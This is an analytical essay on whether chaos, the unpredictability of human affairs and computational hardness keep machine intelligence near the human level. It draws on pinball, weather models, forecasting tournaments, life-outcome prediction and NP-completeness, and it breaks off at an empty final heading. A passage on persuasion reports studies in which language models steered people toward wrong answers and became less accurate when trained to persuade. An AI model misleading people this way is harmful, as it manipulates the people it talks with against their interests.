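No simulation of a chaotic system, such as the weather, stays accurate for long, which limits how far a machine can use simulation instead of waiting for experiments to finish. Small differences in the starting state grow exponentially, so a forecast based on slightly wrong measurements eventually becomes no better than a guess from long-run averages. The time this takes is the system's prediction horizon.

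### Better measurements, slightly longer forecasts

If a forecast starts with an error of $\delta_0$ and the error grows at a rate $\lambda$, then after time $t$ the error is

$$\delta(t) = \delta_0 e^{\lambda t}$$

Let $\Delta$ be the largest error the forecaster can tolerate. Setting $\delta(t) = \Delta$ and solving for the time gives the horizon:

$$T = \frac{1}{\lambda} \ln\frac{\Delta}{\delta_0}$$

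The length of a forecast grows with the logarithm of measurement precision, so large improvements in measurement extend it only a little. Suppose errors double every day. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely adds about ten days, since $2^{10}$ is about 1,000, and the next ten days require another thousandfold improvement. Faster computers don't extend the forecast once calculation errors are smaller than measurement errors.

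### Twelve bounces

AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) gives pinball as an example of a game in which no intelligence can plan far ahead. In a simplified version, a ball rolls without friction between three disks. Each disk has a radius of $R = 2$ cm, and neighbouring disks are $L = 5$ cm apart.

Imagine two balls travelling side by side, a tiny distance $d$ apart, towards the same disk. Because the disk is curved, they strike it at slightly different angles, and they leave in directions that differ by at least $2d/R$ (in radians). By the time they have crossed to the next disk, the distance between them is at least

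$$L \times \frac{2d}{R} = 5d$$

Every bounce therefore multiplies an error in the ball's position by at least five. An error the size of an atom, $10^{-10}$ metres, grows to $5^{12} \times 10^{-10}$ metres, or 2.4 cm, after 12 bounces. This is more than the radius of a disk, so a ball that should have hit the centre could miss the disk. Measuring a thousand times more precisely would extend the prediction by only $\ln 1000 / \ln 5 \approx 4.3$ bounces.

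Some uncertainty would remain however good the instruments were. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, write that Heisenberg's uncertainty principle guarantees errors at the atomic scale. That is true of a single atom, but the quantum limit shrinks as mass increases. For an 80-gram steel ball that takes a twentieth of a second to cross between disks, it is roughly

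$$\sqrt{\frac{\hbar t}{m}} \approx 10^{-17} \text{ metres}$$

which is ten million times smaller than an atom.

Heat matters much more. At room temperature the ball has a random thermal speed of about $\sqrt{k_B T/m} \approx 2 \times 10^{-10}$ metres per second, where $T$ is now the temperature. This shifts the ball by about $10^{-11}$ metres during each crossing. Measuring the ball once wouldn't solve this, because vibrations in the disks could give it a new kick of roughly that size at every bounce.

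| Initial error | Bounces until the error reaches 1 cm |
|---|---|
| A tenth of a millimetre | 2.9 |
| A thousandth of a millimetre | 5.7 |
| The size of an atom | 11.4 |
| Thermal floor | 12.9 |
| Quantum floor | 21.5 |

A player who can aim to within a tenth of a millimetre can predict about three bounces. A perfect machine at room temperature could predict about 13, but it would need ten million times the player's precision to predict just over four times as many.

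### Predicting the ball and playing the game

Heninger and Johnson argue that, because of chaos, even a mind with unlimited computing power could not do some things well. Machines can't outplay the best people at Nim because people can already play it perfectly, but there can also be little room to improve on human performance because a task is too hard for anyone ever to do well. They think many predictions about chaotic systems are this hard, and conclude that extra intelligence brings diminishing returns wherever success depends on such predictions.

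They expect ample room for improvement at many tasks and don't claim that this covers everything. They also note that the statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable even when its exact path is not. For example, weather records show how often it rains in London in a given month, though nobody can say whether it will rain there on a particular day next year. In some chaotic systems, however, even the statistics change unpredictably.

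The argument works for prediction, but it is much weaker for skill. Expert pinball players keep the ball away from the chaotic part of the table instead of trying to foresee 12 bounces. They catch it on a flipper, hold it still and send it up a ramp that returns it to the flippers. Each catch removes the error that has built up. If a machine could nudge the ball back to within a tenth of a millimetre of its intended path after every bounce, the error would never exceed about half a millimetre, however long the game lasted. Chaos even helps a controller in one way, because small pushes have large effects.

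AI Impacts accepts part of this. It says a machine could beat people at pinball by reacting faster or by avoiding the most chaotic parts of the board. It adds that people can partly control the weather, for example by seeding clouds, although they would need to adjust their actions daily as new errors grew.

A planner can also choose plans that don't depend on unpredictable facts. A town can build a sea wall without knowing which year a great storm will come. Anyone arguing that chaos keeps machines near the human level would have to show that people already exploit nearly all the predictable structure in the world. Without that premise, the argument would have applied equally well in 1900, and people have since learned to predict a great deal more.

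Controlling a chaotic system requires timely information and a way to act on it. A plan that had to run for years without correction, through a long chain of chaotic events, would probably fail no matter how intelligent the planner was.

### The two-week limit

Weather is a good test of these ideas because forecasters can check their predictions every day. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace the best-known limit on weather forecasting to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues. Errors in an early computer model doubled every five days, and extrapolating from that rate suggested that forecasts could not be useful beyond about two weeks.

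In 1969 Edward Lorenz described a more serious obstacle. The horizon formula assumes that errors of all sizes grow at the same rate, but in the atmosphere the smallest errors seem to grow fastest. An error in the position of a thundercloud spreads within hours, while an error in a continent-sized weather system takes days to grow.

Suppose an error takes six days to spread from medium-sized weather patterns to the largest ones, three days to reach the medium-sized ones from those a size smaller, and so on, halving each time. However small the error is at the start, it reaches the largest patterns within $6 + 3 + 1.5 + \dots = 12$ days. This is the butterfly effect in its strict sense. In ordinary chaos, each tenfold improvement in measurement adds the same amount of time to a forecast, but with the butterfly effect each one adds less than the last, and the total never passes a fixed limit.

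In *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig looked for such a limit in ICON, a model that solves the physical equations of the atmosphere. They reduced the starting errors step by step from today's level to a thousandth of it. The forecast horizon grew steadily until the errors were about a tenth of today's, then levelled off at 12 to 13 days.

They counted a forecast as useless once its uncertainty about high-altitude winds reached a quarter of its maximum, and the exact figure depends on that definition. All their runs also started from the same date in June 2021. Vonich and Hakim cite other physics-based experiments in which errors levelled off after 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics. Heninger and Johnson estimate that current simulations are useful for about ten days, so even perfect measurements might add only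 a few days to forecasts for Europe or North America.

### Machines that learned the weather

AI weather models use about 40 years of records to learn how the atmosphere changes over a period of hours, rather than solving the physical equations. They produce longer forecasts by feeding their own output back in.

Lorenz and others doubted that anyone could forecast well from past records alone. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that it would take $10^{30}$ years of data. But that estimate applies only to the method of searching the records for a day almost identical to today and seeing what happened next. Neural networks learn more general patterns, and can apply what they learn from a storm in one region to a similar storm in another.

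The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) began issuing AI forecasts in 2025. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* (2026) reports that its AI system outperforms its physics-based one on most variables, with errors 5 to 15% lower. If errors doubled every day, a 15% reduction would give five to six hours of extra warning. The real gain may be larger, because large errors grow more slowly. dpa-AFX's *Google Unveils WeatherNext 3 AI Model For More Accurate Weather Forecasts* (2026) reports that Google's newest model beat the American and European forecasting systems and other leading AI models in tests of temperature, wind speed and humidity.

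These results are mostly about average performance. Gascón, Haiden and Vannière of ECMWF regard the prediction of extreme events as an open question, and Hassanzadeh and colleagues list unprecedented extremes among the known failures of AI models.

AI can also make useful weather forecasts more than two weeks ahead, if they aren't too detailed. Dong and Mengaldo (2026), in *S2S-JEPA*, trained a model to predict only the slowly changing parts of the atmosphere. It roughly matched ECMWF's physics-based forecasts and beat them on several measures five to six weeks ahead. This is consistent with the two-week limit, which applies to the weather on particular days.

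### Thirty-day forecasts in hindsight

Vonich and Hakim challenged the limit itself. They ran GraphCast, an AI model from Google DeepMind, on weather from 2020 and compared each forecast with the actual weather. They then calculated which small changes to the starting state would reduce the error, made those changes and repeated the process over increasingly long periods. The changes were about as large as the usual errors in estimates of the atmosphere's state, so the new starting states were plausible.

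Vonich and Hakim used the weather that followed each starting time to find a starting state that gave a more accurate forecast. Across 732 starting times, this cut the error after ten days by 86% on average. For 61 of those times, they extended the process to 32 days, and the resulting forecasts stayed useful by a common standard for 27.5 days and had some skill until day 33. They concluded that large-scale weather is probably predictable for at least that long. But nobody can use the method to forecast next month, because the method requires data on the later weather.

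The main objection is that AI models may not reproduce the way errors grow in the real atmosphere. Selz and Craig (2023) found no butterfly effect in Pangu-Weather, another AI model. In their later study, none of six AI models reproduced it consistently. When they ran ICON at its finest resolution, the energy of tiny wind errors grew about 100,000-fold in 12 hours. Pangu-Weather showed no such growth, and its results implied that better measurements could extend forecasts indefinitely. GraphCast did show rapid early growth, but this came from numerical noise and had no clear connection with rain or storms. In *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?*, Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues (2026) similarly found that, in year-long runs of nine AI models, the stable ones removed noise from their inputs.

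Vonich and Hakim can reasonably reply that they compared GraphCast's forecasts with real weather, not with another run of the same model. The remaining dispute is whether their changes corrected mistakes in the starting state or compensated for faults in GraphCast.

Several results suggest that much of the improvement came from compensating for faults in GraphCast. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting states to Pangu-Weather, the error after four days fell by only 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast. Their follow-up study, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), left the starting state alone and adjusted GraphCast itself. This reduced the ten-day error by 76%, almost as much as the 79% from adjusting the starting state, so a close fit to the weather doesn't show that the starting state is right.

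The researchers also tried accepting a change to the starting state only if it improved Pangu-Weather's forecast too. GraphCast's gain from the new starting states then fell from 79% to 31% on their measure of large-scale pressure patterns. They are now uncertain whether the 30-day result is evidence of a longer limit, because the method may be partly overfitting, or matching chance features of one stretch of weather.

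In one of the original results, forecasts that Vonich and Hakim had fitted to only the first 14 days stayed better than ordinary ones until nearly day 30. This result does not settle this worry, because a forecast that is still close to the truth on day 14 is much like a new forecast that starts on day 14, which we would expect to be useful for another two weeks.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues think AI models forecast so well partly because they lack the butterfly effect. The training data leave out the smallest and fastest motions, so the models learn the average effect of those motions without the rapid error growth they cause. When the AI model Pangu-Weather was run in one-hour steps, its errors grew more like those of physics-based models, but its forecasts stayed skilful for only 2.0 days, compared with 9.3 days in 24-hour steps.

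If that explanation is right, AI models forecast well but are poor evidence about the ultimate limit. The two-week estimate also depends heavily on simulations, and the physics-based ones have their own faults, but it is still the better-supported figure. A 30-day limit would still apply to both people and machines, since neither can measure the atmosphere perfectly.

### Does matching a mind require modelling one?

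The AI entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith draw a much stronger conclusion from complexity. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), they argue that machines can never equal human intelligence, because it is an ability of a complex system, the brain and nervous system, and nobody can model such a system mathematically in a way that would let it run on a computer. Chaos is one of several reasons they give for why such a model is impossible. Another is that the brain's behaviour keeps changing with its history and surroundings, so past samples are a poor guide to the future.

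The claim that brains are unpredictable has some support. AI Impacts reports that chaos in neurons typically amplifies errors in less than a second. Even the most accurate copy of a brain that physics allows would therefore soon behave differently from the original.

But a machine doesn't have to predict a particular brain to match what that brain can do. The copy would have different thoughts from the original after a second or so, but it could still be just as good at mathematics. A climate simulation can produce realistic storms without correctly predicting the date of any real storm. A machine also doesn't need to copy a brain. Stockfish beats grandmasters without modelling their neurons, and the AI systems that settled hundreds of open problems in 2026 didn't simulate any mathematician.

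Landgrebe and Smith could answer that chess and formal proof are unusually well-defined, and that open-ended situations need something as complex as a brain. That may be true, but it doesn't follow from the difficulty of modelling brains. They also predicted that machines would not master human language. Language models now converse fluently on almost any subject, though they still make mistakes that a careful person would not.

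AI Impacts suggests that chaos may be essential to some of what brains do, since evolution would otherwise have removed more of it. If chaos helps by adding variety, a random number generator could do the same. An ordinary computer might be unable to match a brain if thinking depended on quantum effects in some deeper way, but AI Impacts acknowledges that practically all neuroscientists reject that idea.

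Landgrebe and Smith have a stronger argument about novelty, because a system that learns from past data may fail when something happens that is unlike anything in that data. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite a finding by Zhongwei Zhang and others that physics-based models forecast record-breaking weather better than AI models do. Those physics-based models also run on computers, so the weakness is limited to machines that learn only from past data.

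## How much does imperfect prediction limit a machine in human affairs?

Unlike the weather, elections, marriages and price wars follow no known equations, and the people involved may change their plans when they hear a forecast. If no one, human or machine, can predict human affairs far ahead, machines that excel at mathematics might do little better than people at politics or business.

### The rising price of foresight

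*How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (Sotala, 2017) credits Monica Anderson (2010) and the machine learning researcher Neil Lawrence (2016) with the argument that extra intelligence brings little benefit past a certain point, because looking further ahead means weighing exponentially more possibilities.

Suppose each event in a plan can turn out in ten ways. A planner who examines every possible sequence of $n$ events has to consider $10^n$ of them. With enough computing power for $C$ sequences, the planner can look ahead

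$$n = \log_{10} C$$

events, so a million times more computing power adds only six. Lawrence adds that every model simplifies the world, and that the resulting errors build up until further computation makes no difference. He nevertheless expected machine intelligence to level off a long way above the human level.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think people are already close to the best possible performance at some important tasks. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think most of the remaining error in both tasks is due to chance. For forecasting, they compare AI with individual experts and particularly with teams that use simple automated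 tools. They admit it is unclear how much allowance to make for minor human weaknesses, such as poorly calibrated confidence.

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) accepts that more computing power greatly improves theorem proving, coding and chess, but he expects diminishing returns in decisions about people, markets and societies because there isn't enough reliable information to reason from. For example, no system could predict exactly who will commit which crime and when, since nobody has data on people's feelings and circumstances from moment to moment. He also says that human experts are hard to beat, but he cites Narayanan and Kapoor for this, so his paper is not independent evidence for it.

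The exponential part of the argument applies only to a planner that examines every possibility. Heylighen himself explains that language models avoid this by learning from human writing which next steps are plausible, so they never consider most of the others. Experienced firefighters do much the same when they recognise a typical garage fire and know at once how to respond. How far ahead such a planner can see depends on how regular the world is, and can't be worked out from the number of possible futures alone.

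### How good are human forecasters?

Sotala agrees that prediction has limits but sees no reason to think people are near them. One piece of evidence is a 1992 comparison of professions by the psychologist James Shanteau, in which weather forecasters, accountants and chess masters performed well, while parole officers, clinical psychologists and stockbrokers performed badly, often no better than novices. The difference seems largely due to feedback. A weather forecaster learns the next day whether the forecast was right, but an intelligence analyst may never find out.

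A machine in the analyst's job would also lack this feedback, although it could study far more old cases than any person. In some fields, there may also be nothing to learn. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein argued in 2009 that intuition is trustworthy only where stable cues point to what will happen, and they thought long-term political forecasting had practically none. The psychologist Philip Tetlock had found that experts' long-range political forecasts were no better than those of newspaper readers.

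Sotala replies that whether a field has usable cues depends partly on who is looking for them. Weather forecasting was mostly guesswork until meteorologists developed better theories. Memory also limits how much people can consider. Klein found that people's mental simulations usually involve about three causes and six steps. Computer models can track thousands of variables, though combining very different kinds of knowledge in one model is hard.

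Tetlock's later research gives a more encouraging picture of what people can do. In his Good Judgment Project, volunteers estimated the probabilities of events such as a North Korean missile test, and the best of them became known as superforecasters. The project scored them with the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question, let $p$ be the probability given to "yes", and let $o$ be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The score is

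$$B = (p - o)^2 + \big((1-p) - (1-o)\big)^2 = 2(p-o)^2$$

and lower is better. In 2014 one superforecaster gave an 80% chance that Saudi Arabia would not support cuts in oil production. It didn't, so the forecast scored $2 \times 0.2^2 = 0.08$. Had the Saudis supported the cuts, the score would have been $2 \times 0.8^2 = 1.28$. Somebody who always says 50% scores 0.5.

At the end of the first year, according to Sotala, superforecasters averaged 0.25 and the other participants 0.37. Someone who always gave the correct answer a probability of about 65% would score 0.25, and a probability of about 57% would score 0.37. The project chose the superforecasters for their first-year results, so luck exaggerates the gap between the groups. But the superforecasters scored 0.07 by the end of the second year, and luck alone would not have carried over.

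Their forecasts 300 days ahead were also more accurate than other people's forecasts 100 days ahead. Some of them spent only a few hours a day on many questions, so they probably didn't consider vastly more possibilities than other people. At least in this case, forecasting three times as far ahead did not take exponentially more effort.

In an early draft of his paper, Sotala concludes that limits on prediction do not pose "much of a meaningful upper bound" on AI in practice. In the abstract of the revised version, he claims only that AI could still improve substantially on human intelligence. The evidence fits this weaker claim better. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept all the findings about superforecasters, because they don't expect machines to beat these trained forecasters.

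### Machines against superforecasters

ForecastBench, a continuing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares superforecasters and models directly. It asks about events that haven't happened yet, so no model can have seen the answers in training. It uses the common version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 1, which is half the version above, and adjusts for question difficulty. In October 2025 the institute reported that superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. That is like always giving the correct answer a probability of 72% rather than 68%.

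The institute's straight-line projection was that models would match superforecasters around November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction allows for a tie, but it would be wrong if models later scored much better than teams of superforecasters.

How much better anyone could score depends on chance. If an event has a true probability $q$ given everything anyone could know, and a forecaster says $p$, the expected score on this scale is

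$$q(1-q) + (p-q)^2$$

No forecaster can remove the $q(1-q)$ part. For an event with a 70% chance, a perfect forecaster has an expected score of 0.21, and someone who says 60% has an expected score of 0.22. Misjudging the chance by ten percentage points raises the expected score by only 0.01. By the same formula, if superforecasters were perfect, the 0.02 gap between them and GPT-4.5 would mean the model's probabilities were typically about 14 points off.

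If nearly all of the superforecasters' 0.081 comes from chance, Narayanan and Kapoor are right and no machine can do much better. But a machine could forecast better than the best people if a good part of the 0.081 comes from misjudgement. Each event happens only once, so nobody can measure $q$ directly, and the most convincing way to show that people are not at the limit is to forecast more accurately than they do.

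Forecasts about AI suggest that people's predictions can be far off. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts and concluded that almost everyone had expected too little progress. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off, AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, had predicted that models would score 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of the year, and they reached 94% by September.

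Nearly all the misses were in the same direction, whereas pure chance would have produced misses in both. This suggests that forecasters shared a mistaken assumption, which better inference might have corrected. But the questions were closely related, so a single surprise about the speed of AI progress could explain most of the errors. Company leaders also had information that superforecasters didn't.

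### A contest to predict children's lives

The most quoted evidence for the sceptics comes from the Fragile Families Challenge, which Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) describe in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*. A long-running study had followed thousands of American families with a child born around 2000 in one of 20 large cities. The contestants received 12,942 survey variables, covering each child's life from birth to age nine. They had to predict six outcomes at age 15:

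- the child's school grades;
- the child's grit, or perseverance;
- the household's material hardship;
- whether the family had been evicted;
- whether the main caregiver had been laid off;
- whether the main caregiver had taken part in job training.

Contestants could train their models on 2,121 families whose outcomes they knew. The organisers then tested the models on families whose outcomes they had kept secret, using the measure

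$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

where $y_i$ is the real outcome, $\hat{y}_i$ the prediction and $\bar{y}$ the average in the training data. A perfect model scores 1, and one that predicts the average for everybody scores 0.

The measure matters because some outcomes are rare. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* reports that only 6% of the training families had been evicted. A model that predicted no evictions would therefore be right about 94% of the time but would identify none of the evicted families.

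The best $R^2$ that any of the 160 teams achieved was about 0.2 for grades and for material hardship, and about 0.05 for each of the other outcomes. The exact figure for grades, 0.19, means that the typical error was $\sqrt{1 - 0.19} = 0.9$ times what it would have been if the model had predicted the average for every child. The best models were only slightly better than a simple baseline that Salganik and colleagues built from four variables. Three were the mother's education, marital status and race or ethnicity when the child was born, and the fourth was a measure related to the outcome, taken when the child was nine.

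The contest compared complicated models with simple ones, and no social workers or teachers competed, so it can't show how much better than people a machine could predict. It does show that complicated models gained little from those particular data. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes* (2026) reports a similar failure across a much wider range of outcomes.

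### Chance, missing data and weak inference

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues interviewed members of 40 of the families to find out why the grades were so hard to predict (*The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, 2024). They deliberately included many children whose grades were far from the best model's prediction.

Bella's father died unexpectedly after the last survey that the models could use. Her mother became depressed, and Bella eventually dropped out of school. Charles attended an online school, usually from the family dining room. In the term for which the model predicted his grades, he worked in the basement, where he often played video games. His grade average was 1.75, while the model had predicted 3.15.

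Other surprises had causes that a better survey could have recorded. An elderly neighbour got Lola ready for school each morning while her mother was in trouble, and Lola's grade average was 3.75, higher than the predicted 3.04. Hennessey said at age nine that she was "not very close" to her mother, which was the lowest option on the form, and her answer did not show that the relationship was violent.

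Lundberg and colleagues call all of these cases irreducible error, meaning differences between people who look identical in the data. *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* (2024) objects to treating such error as fixed, because what nobody can predict from one set of data may be easy to predict from another. The difference matters a great deal for machines. Let $X$ be the data a forecaster has, $Z$ everything that anyone could have measured by the time of the forecast, including $X$, and $f(X)$ the forecast of an outcome $Y$. The average squared error then divides into chance, missing data and weak inference, in that order:

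$$E\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid Z)\big] + E\big[(E[Y \mid Z] - E[Y \mid X])^2\big] + E\big[(E[Y \mid X] - f(X))^2\big]$$

No machine can predict chance events. The death of Bella's father may be an example, if nothing measurable when she was nine pointed to it. Lola's neighbour is an example of missing data, which more questions could have supplied. Weak inference means learning less from the available data than is possible. Even if all 12,942 survey answers were yes or no, there would be $2^{12{,}942}$ possible combinations, and the contestants had only 2,121 cases to learn from. A machine that already knew a lot about children and schools might learn more from the same cases.

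Interviews can't measure how large each part is, but a contest with far more data gives some indication. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (2026) reports an attempt to predict who would have a child, using official records on four million people for training and another million for testing. The measure was F1, which combines the share of predicted births that happened with the share of actual births that the model predicted. The best score was 0.59, which is what a model with 59% on both would get. The winner used decision trees, an established method. A fine-tuned language model and a neural network trained on sequences of life events both scored 0.57.

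Training on nearly 2,000 times as many cases as in the Fragile Families Challenge still produced only moderate accuracy, so a shortage of cases can't be the whole problem. In a separate part of the contest that used survey data, people's stated intentions to have children were critical. Models trained without them did much worse, and models trained with them did only a little better than a simple baseline that used intentions alone. Official records don't usually contain people's intentions. A machine could ask, but it would depend on people being willing to answer honestly, and some would change their minds.

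### Persuading people without predicting them

Experiments suggest that a machine can persuade people without accurately predicting how each of them will react. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 19 language models discussed 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Tailoring the conversation to the individual helped only a little. Training a model to persuade helped much more, increasing its effect by up to 51%, and models were most persuasive when they filled their replies with facts and evidence. The same changes tended to make their claims less accurate.

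Machines have also beaten people at persuasion in a direct comparison. Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, ran an online quiz in which a chat partner tried to steer each participant towards a right or a wrong answer. Participants followed the language model about 68% of the time and human persuaders about 60% of the time. The human persuaders could earn a bonus for success but were not professionals.

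Participants earned more for correct answers, so those the model misled lost money. In a sense they acted against their own interests, but they didn't know it, and the stakes were small. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar complaint about an earlier test in which models talked people into giving a £20 bonus to charity, which many people do willingly. These experiments don't refute their prediction about serious sacrifices, and no researcher could ethically test it by talking people into ruining themselves. But the experiments do make the broader idea that people are already about as persuasive as anyone could be look much weaker.

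### Acting well without a long forecast

Sotala agrees that no machine could plan for every contingency like a fictional mastermind. But a machine could still win by responding better as events unfold, as good chess players do.

Quick correction can make up for poor foresight in business, as it does in pinball. Suppose demand for a product drifts up or down at random by about one crate a day. A shop that fixes its orders for a year will typically be off by $\sqrt{365} \approx 19$ crates by the end. If it adjusts every week, it will typically be off by no more than $\sqrt{7} \approx 2.6$ crates, and if it adjusts every day, by about one, even though it knows no more about next year's demand. A machine could watch thousands of shops this closely. Quick adjustment is little use, however, when the effects of a decision take years to appear.

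When each attempt takes few resources, making many can make up for a low chance of success on each, as with attempts at a proof, and can even beat better judgement. An investor who backs 50 independent projects, each with a 5% chance of success, has a $1 - 0.95^{50} \approx 92\%$ chance of at least one success. A much better judge who can find a project with a 30% chance of success, but can afford only one, has a 70% chance of ending up with nothing.

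Even a small advantage in prediction can add up. Poker is full of chance, yet skilled players come out ahead over many hands. Suppose a machine wins 51% of its bets at even odds. After 10,000 independent £1 bets, its expected profit is £200, and it has about a 98% chance of being ahead. If it instead stakes 2% of its money each time, its money will typically grow more than sevenfold, ignoring fees.

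Such an advantage would barely affect a score in a forecasting tournament. Saying 51% instead of 50% about events that happen 51% of the time improves the expected Brier score, on the scale from 0 to 1, by $0.01^2$, or one ten-thousandth. Machines could therefore score almost the same as superforecasters and still make far more money, if they could find enough bets.

The bets do have to be independent, and ten thousand copies of a model that share one mistaken assumption about the economy are in effect making a single large bet. Rivals may also copy a successful machine's strategy until its advantage disappears. And some decisions are made only once. A government deciding whether to go to war can't average its results over thousands of wars or reverse the choice a week later, so a machine advising it might do little better than a well-informed team of people.

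## Does computational hardness hold machines near the human level?

A planner who knows every relevant fact can still run out of time to find the best plan. A delivery company, for example, may have a perfect map and a complete list of customers but no practical way to compare every possible route. Some critics of AI expect such problems to keep machines near the human level, because even a very fast computer would take too long to find the best plans and designs.

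### Easy to check, hard to find

Computer scientists judge the difficulty of a problem by how quickly the running time grows with the size of the input, $n$. If an algorithm takes $n^3$ steps, doubling $n$ multiplies the work by eight. If it takes $2^n$ steps, adding one to $n$ doubles the work. At $n = 100$, $n^3$ is a million and $2^n$ is about $10^{30}$.

The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that some algorithm always solves in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of $n$. The class NP contains the problems for which every "yes" has short evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. Every problem in P is also in NP.

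A standard example of a problem in NP is 3-SAT, which asks whether some setting of a row of on-off switches meets a list of conditions. Each condition, or clause, mentions three switches and a position for each, and at least one of the three must be in the position mentioned. With switches $x$, $y$ and $z$, a list of three clauses could be

$$(x \lor y \lor z) \land (\lnot x \lor y \lor \lnot z) \land (x \lor \lnot y \lor z)$$

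where $\lor$ means "or", $\land$ means "and", and $\lnot x$ means that $x$ is off. Three switches have $2^3 = 8$ possible settings. The first clause fails only if all three switches are off, the second only if $x$ and $z$ are on and $y$ is off, and the third only if $y$ alone is on. The other five settings satisfy the whole formula.

Every extra switch doubles the number of settings. A computer that tests a billion settings a second can try every setting of 30 switches in about one second, but would need about 40 trillion years for 100 switches. Given a setting that works, though, the computer can confirm it almost instantly.

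3-SAT is also NP-complete, so every problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time. A polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT would therefore give one for every problem in NP, and P and NP would be the same class. Most experts think they are different, but nobody has proved it. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced 3-SAT algorithms that would refute a stronger assumption about the problem's difficulty, and researchers were still examining them in November. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* explains that the algorithms neither settle P versus NP nor, by themselves, show a practical speed-up.

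### The case for a low ceiling

Many intellectual tasks, such as scheduling flights, planning a robot's movements and fitting a neural network to data, are at least as hard as 3-SAT in their general forms. If the work doubles with each small increase in problem size, more computing power adds very little to the size of problem that can be solved. The table shows the effect of a millionfold increase in computing power for somebody who can now handle problems of size 20.

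| Growth of running time | Size now | Size with a million times more computing |
|---|---|---|
| $n$ | 20 | 20,000,000 |
| $n^2$ | 20 | 20,000 |
| $n^3$ | 20 | 2,000 |
| $2^n$ | 20 | 40 |

If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, the millionfold increase takes six years. In the last row, that growth adds only three or four units of size a year. Genewein and colleagues accept that AI progress would be slow if each new capability needed exponentially more compute, and fast if capabilities grew in proportion to compute, but they don't think anyone can yet say which will happen.

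Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI* collects several versions of the sceptical argument before arguing against it. The writer Ramez Naam points to computational chemistry, which is still hard even though computing power per dollar has grown trillions of times since the field began in the 1950s. Even the fastest and least accurate methods take four times as long when the number of particles doubles. Nathan Myhrvold, formerly Microsoft's chief technology officer, argues that some mathematical problems will always be challenging for computers, so people who work on them need never fear for their jobs. Adams (2026) still defends the idea in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, calling computational complexity a more reliable guide to what AI can do than intuitions about intelligence.

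Concluding from the table that machines will stay near the human level requires five further assumptions: that people need exact solutions, that the hardest cases are typical, that differences in speed matter little, that people are already close to the limit, and that small leads have small effects.

### The shortest tour of Sweden

The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest round trip through a list of places. Ten places allow 181,440 different trips. For the 24,978 places on one well-known map of Sweden, the number of trips has almost 99,000 digits.

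In March 2003 the computer scientist Keld Helsgaun found a tour of Sweden 855,597 units long. He used a program that starts with a rough route and repeatedly replaces a few links when doing so shortens it. According to Eurasia Review, researchers had proved by June that no tour could be shorter than 855,528 units, so Helsgaun's was at most 69 units, or less than 0.01 per cent, too long. In May 2004 they raised this lower bound to 855,597, which proved that his tour was the shortest. The whole computation took the equivalent of about 85 years on a single processor.

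A driver could have used the same tour 14 months earlier. Most of the computing went into proving that no better tour existed, which matters to mathematicians but rarely to a delivery company. Researchers have also found near-optimal tours for much larger problems. Gwern notes that by 2007 they had a world tour of 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.0474% of the best possible length.

However, this example partly supports the sceptics, because once somebody has a tour within 69 units of the best, no intelligence can shorten it by more than 69 units. That leaves almost no room for improvement on that map. A better machine would have to do something else, such as plan faster, handle a bigger map or move the warehouse. Changing the problem is often the best option. Gwern gives the example of warehouse robots, which are worse than people at finding their way around until somebody puts barcodes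 on the floor.

Good approximations can also be hard to find. A random setting of the switches satisfies seven-eighths of the clauses in a 3-SAT formula on average, because each clause fails in only one of eight cases. In the late 1990s Johan Håstad proved that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a noticeably larger share for every formula, even when some setting satisfies all the clauses. So accepting an approximate answer doesn't make 3-SAT easy, at least when the guarantee must cover every formula.

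### Hard cases and ordinary cases

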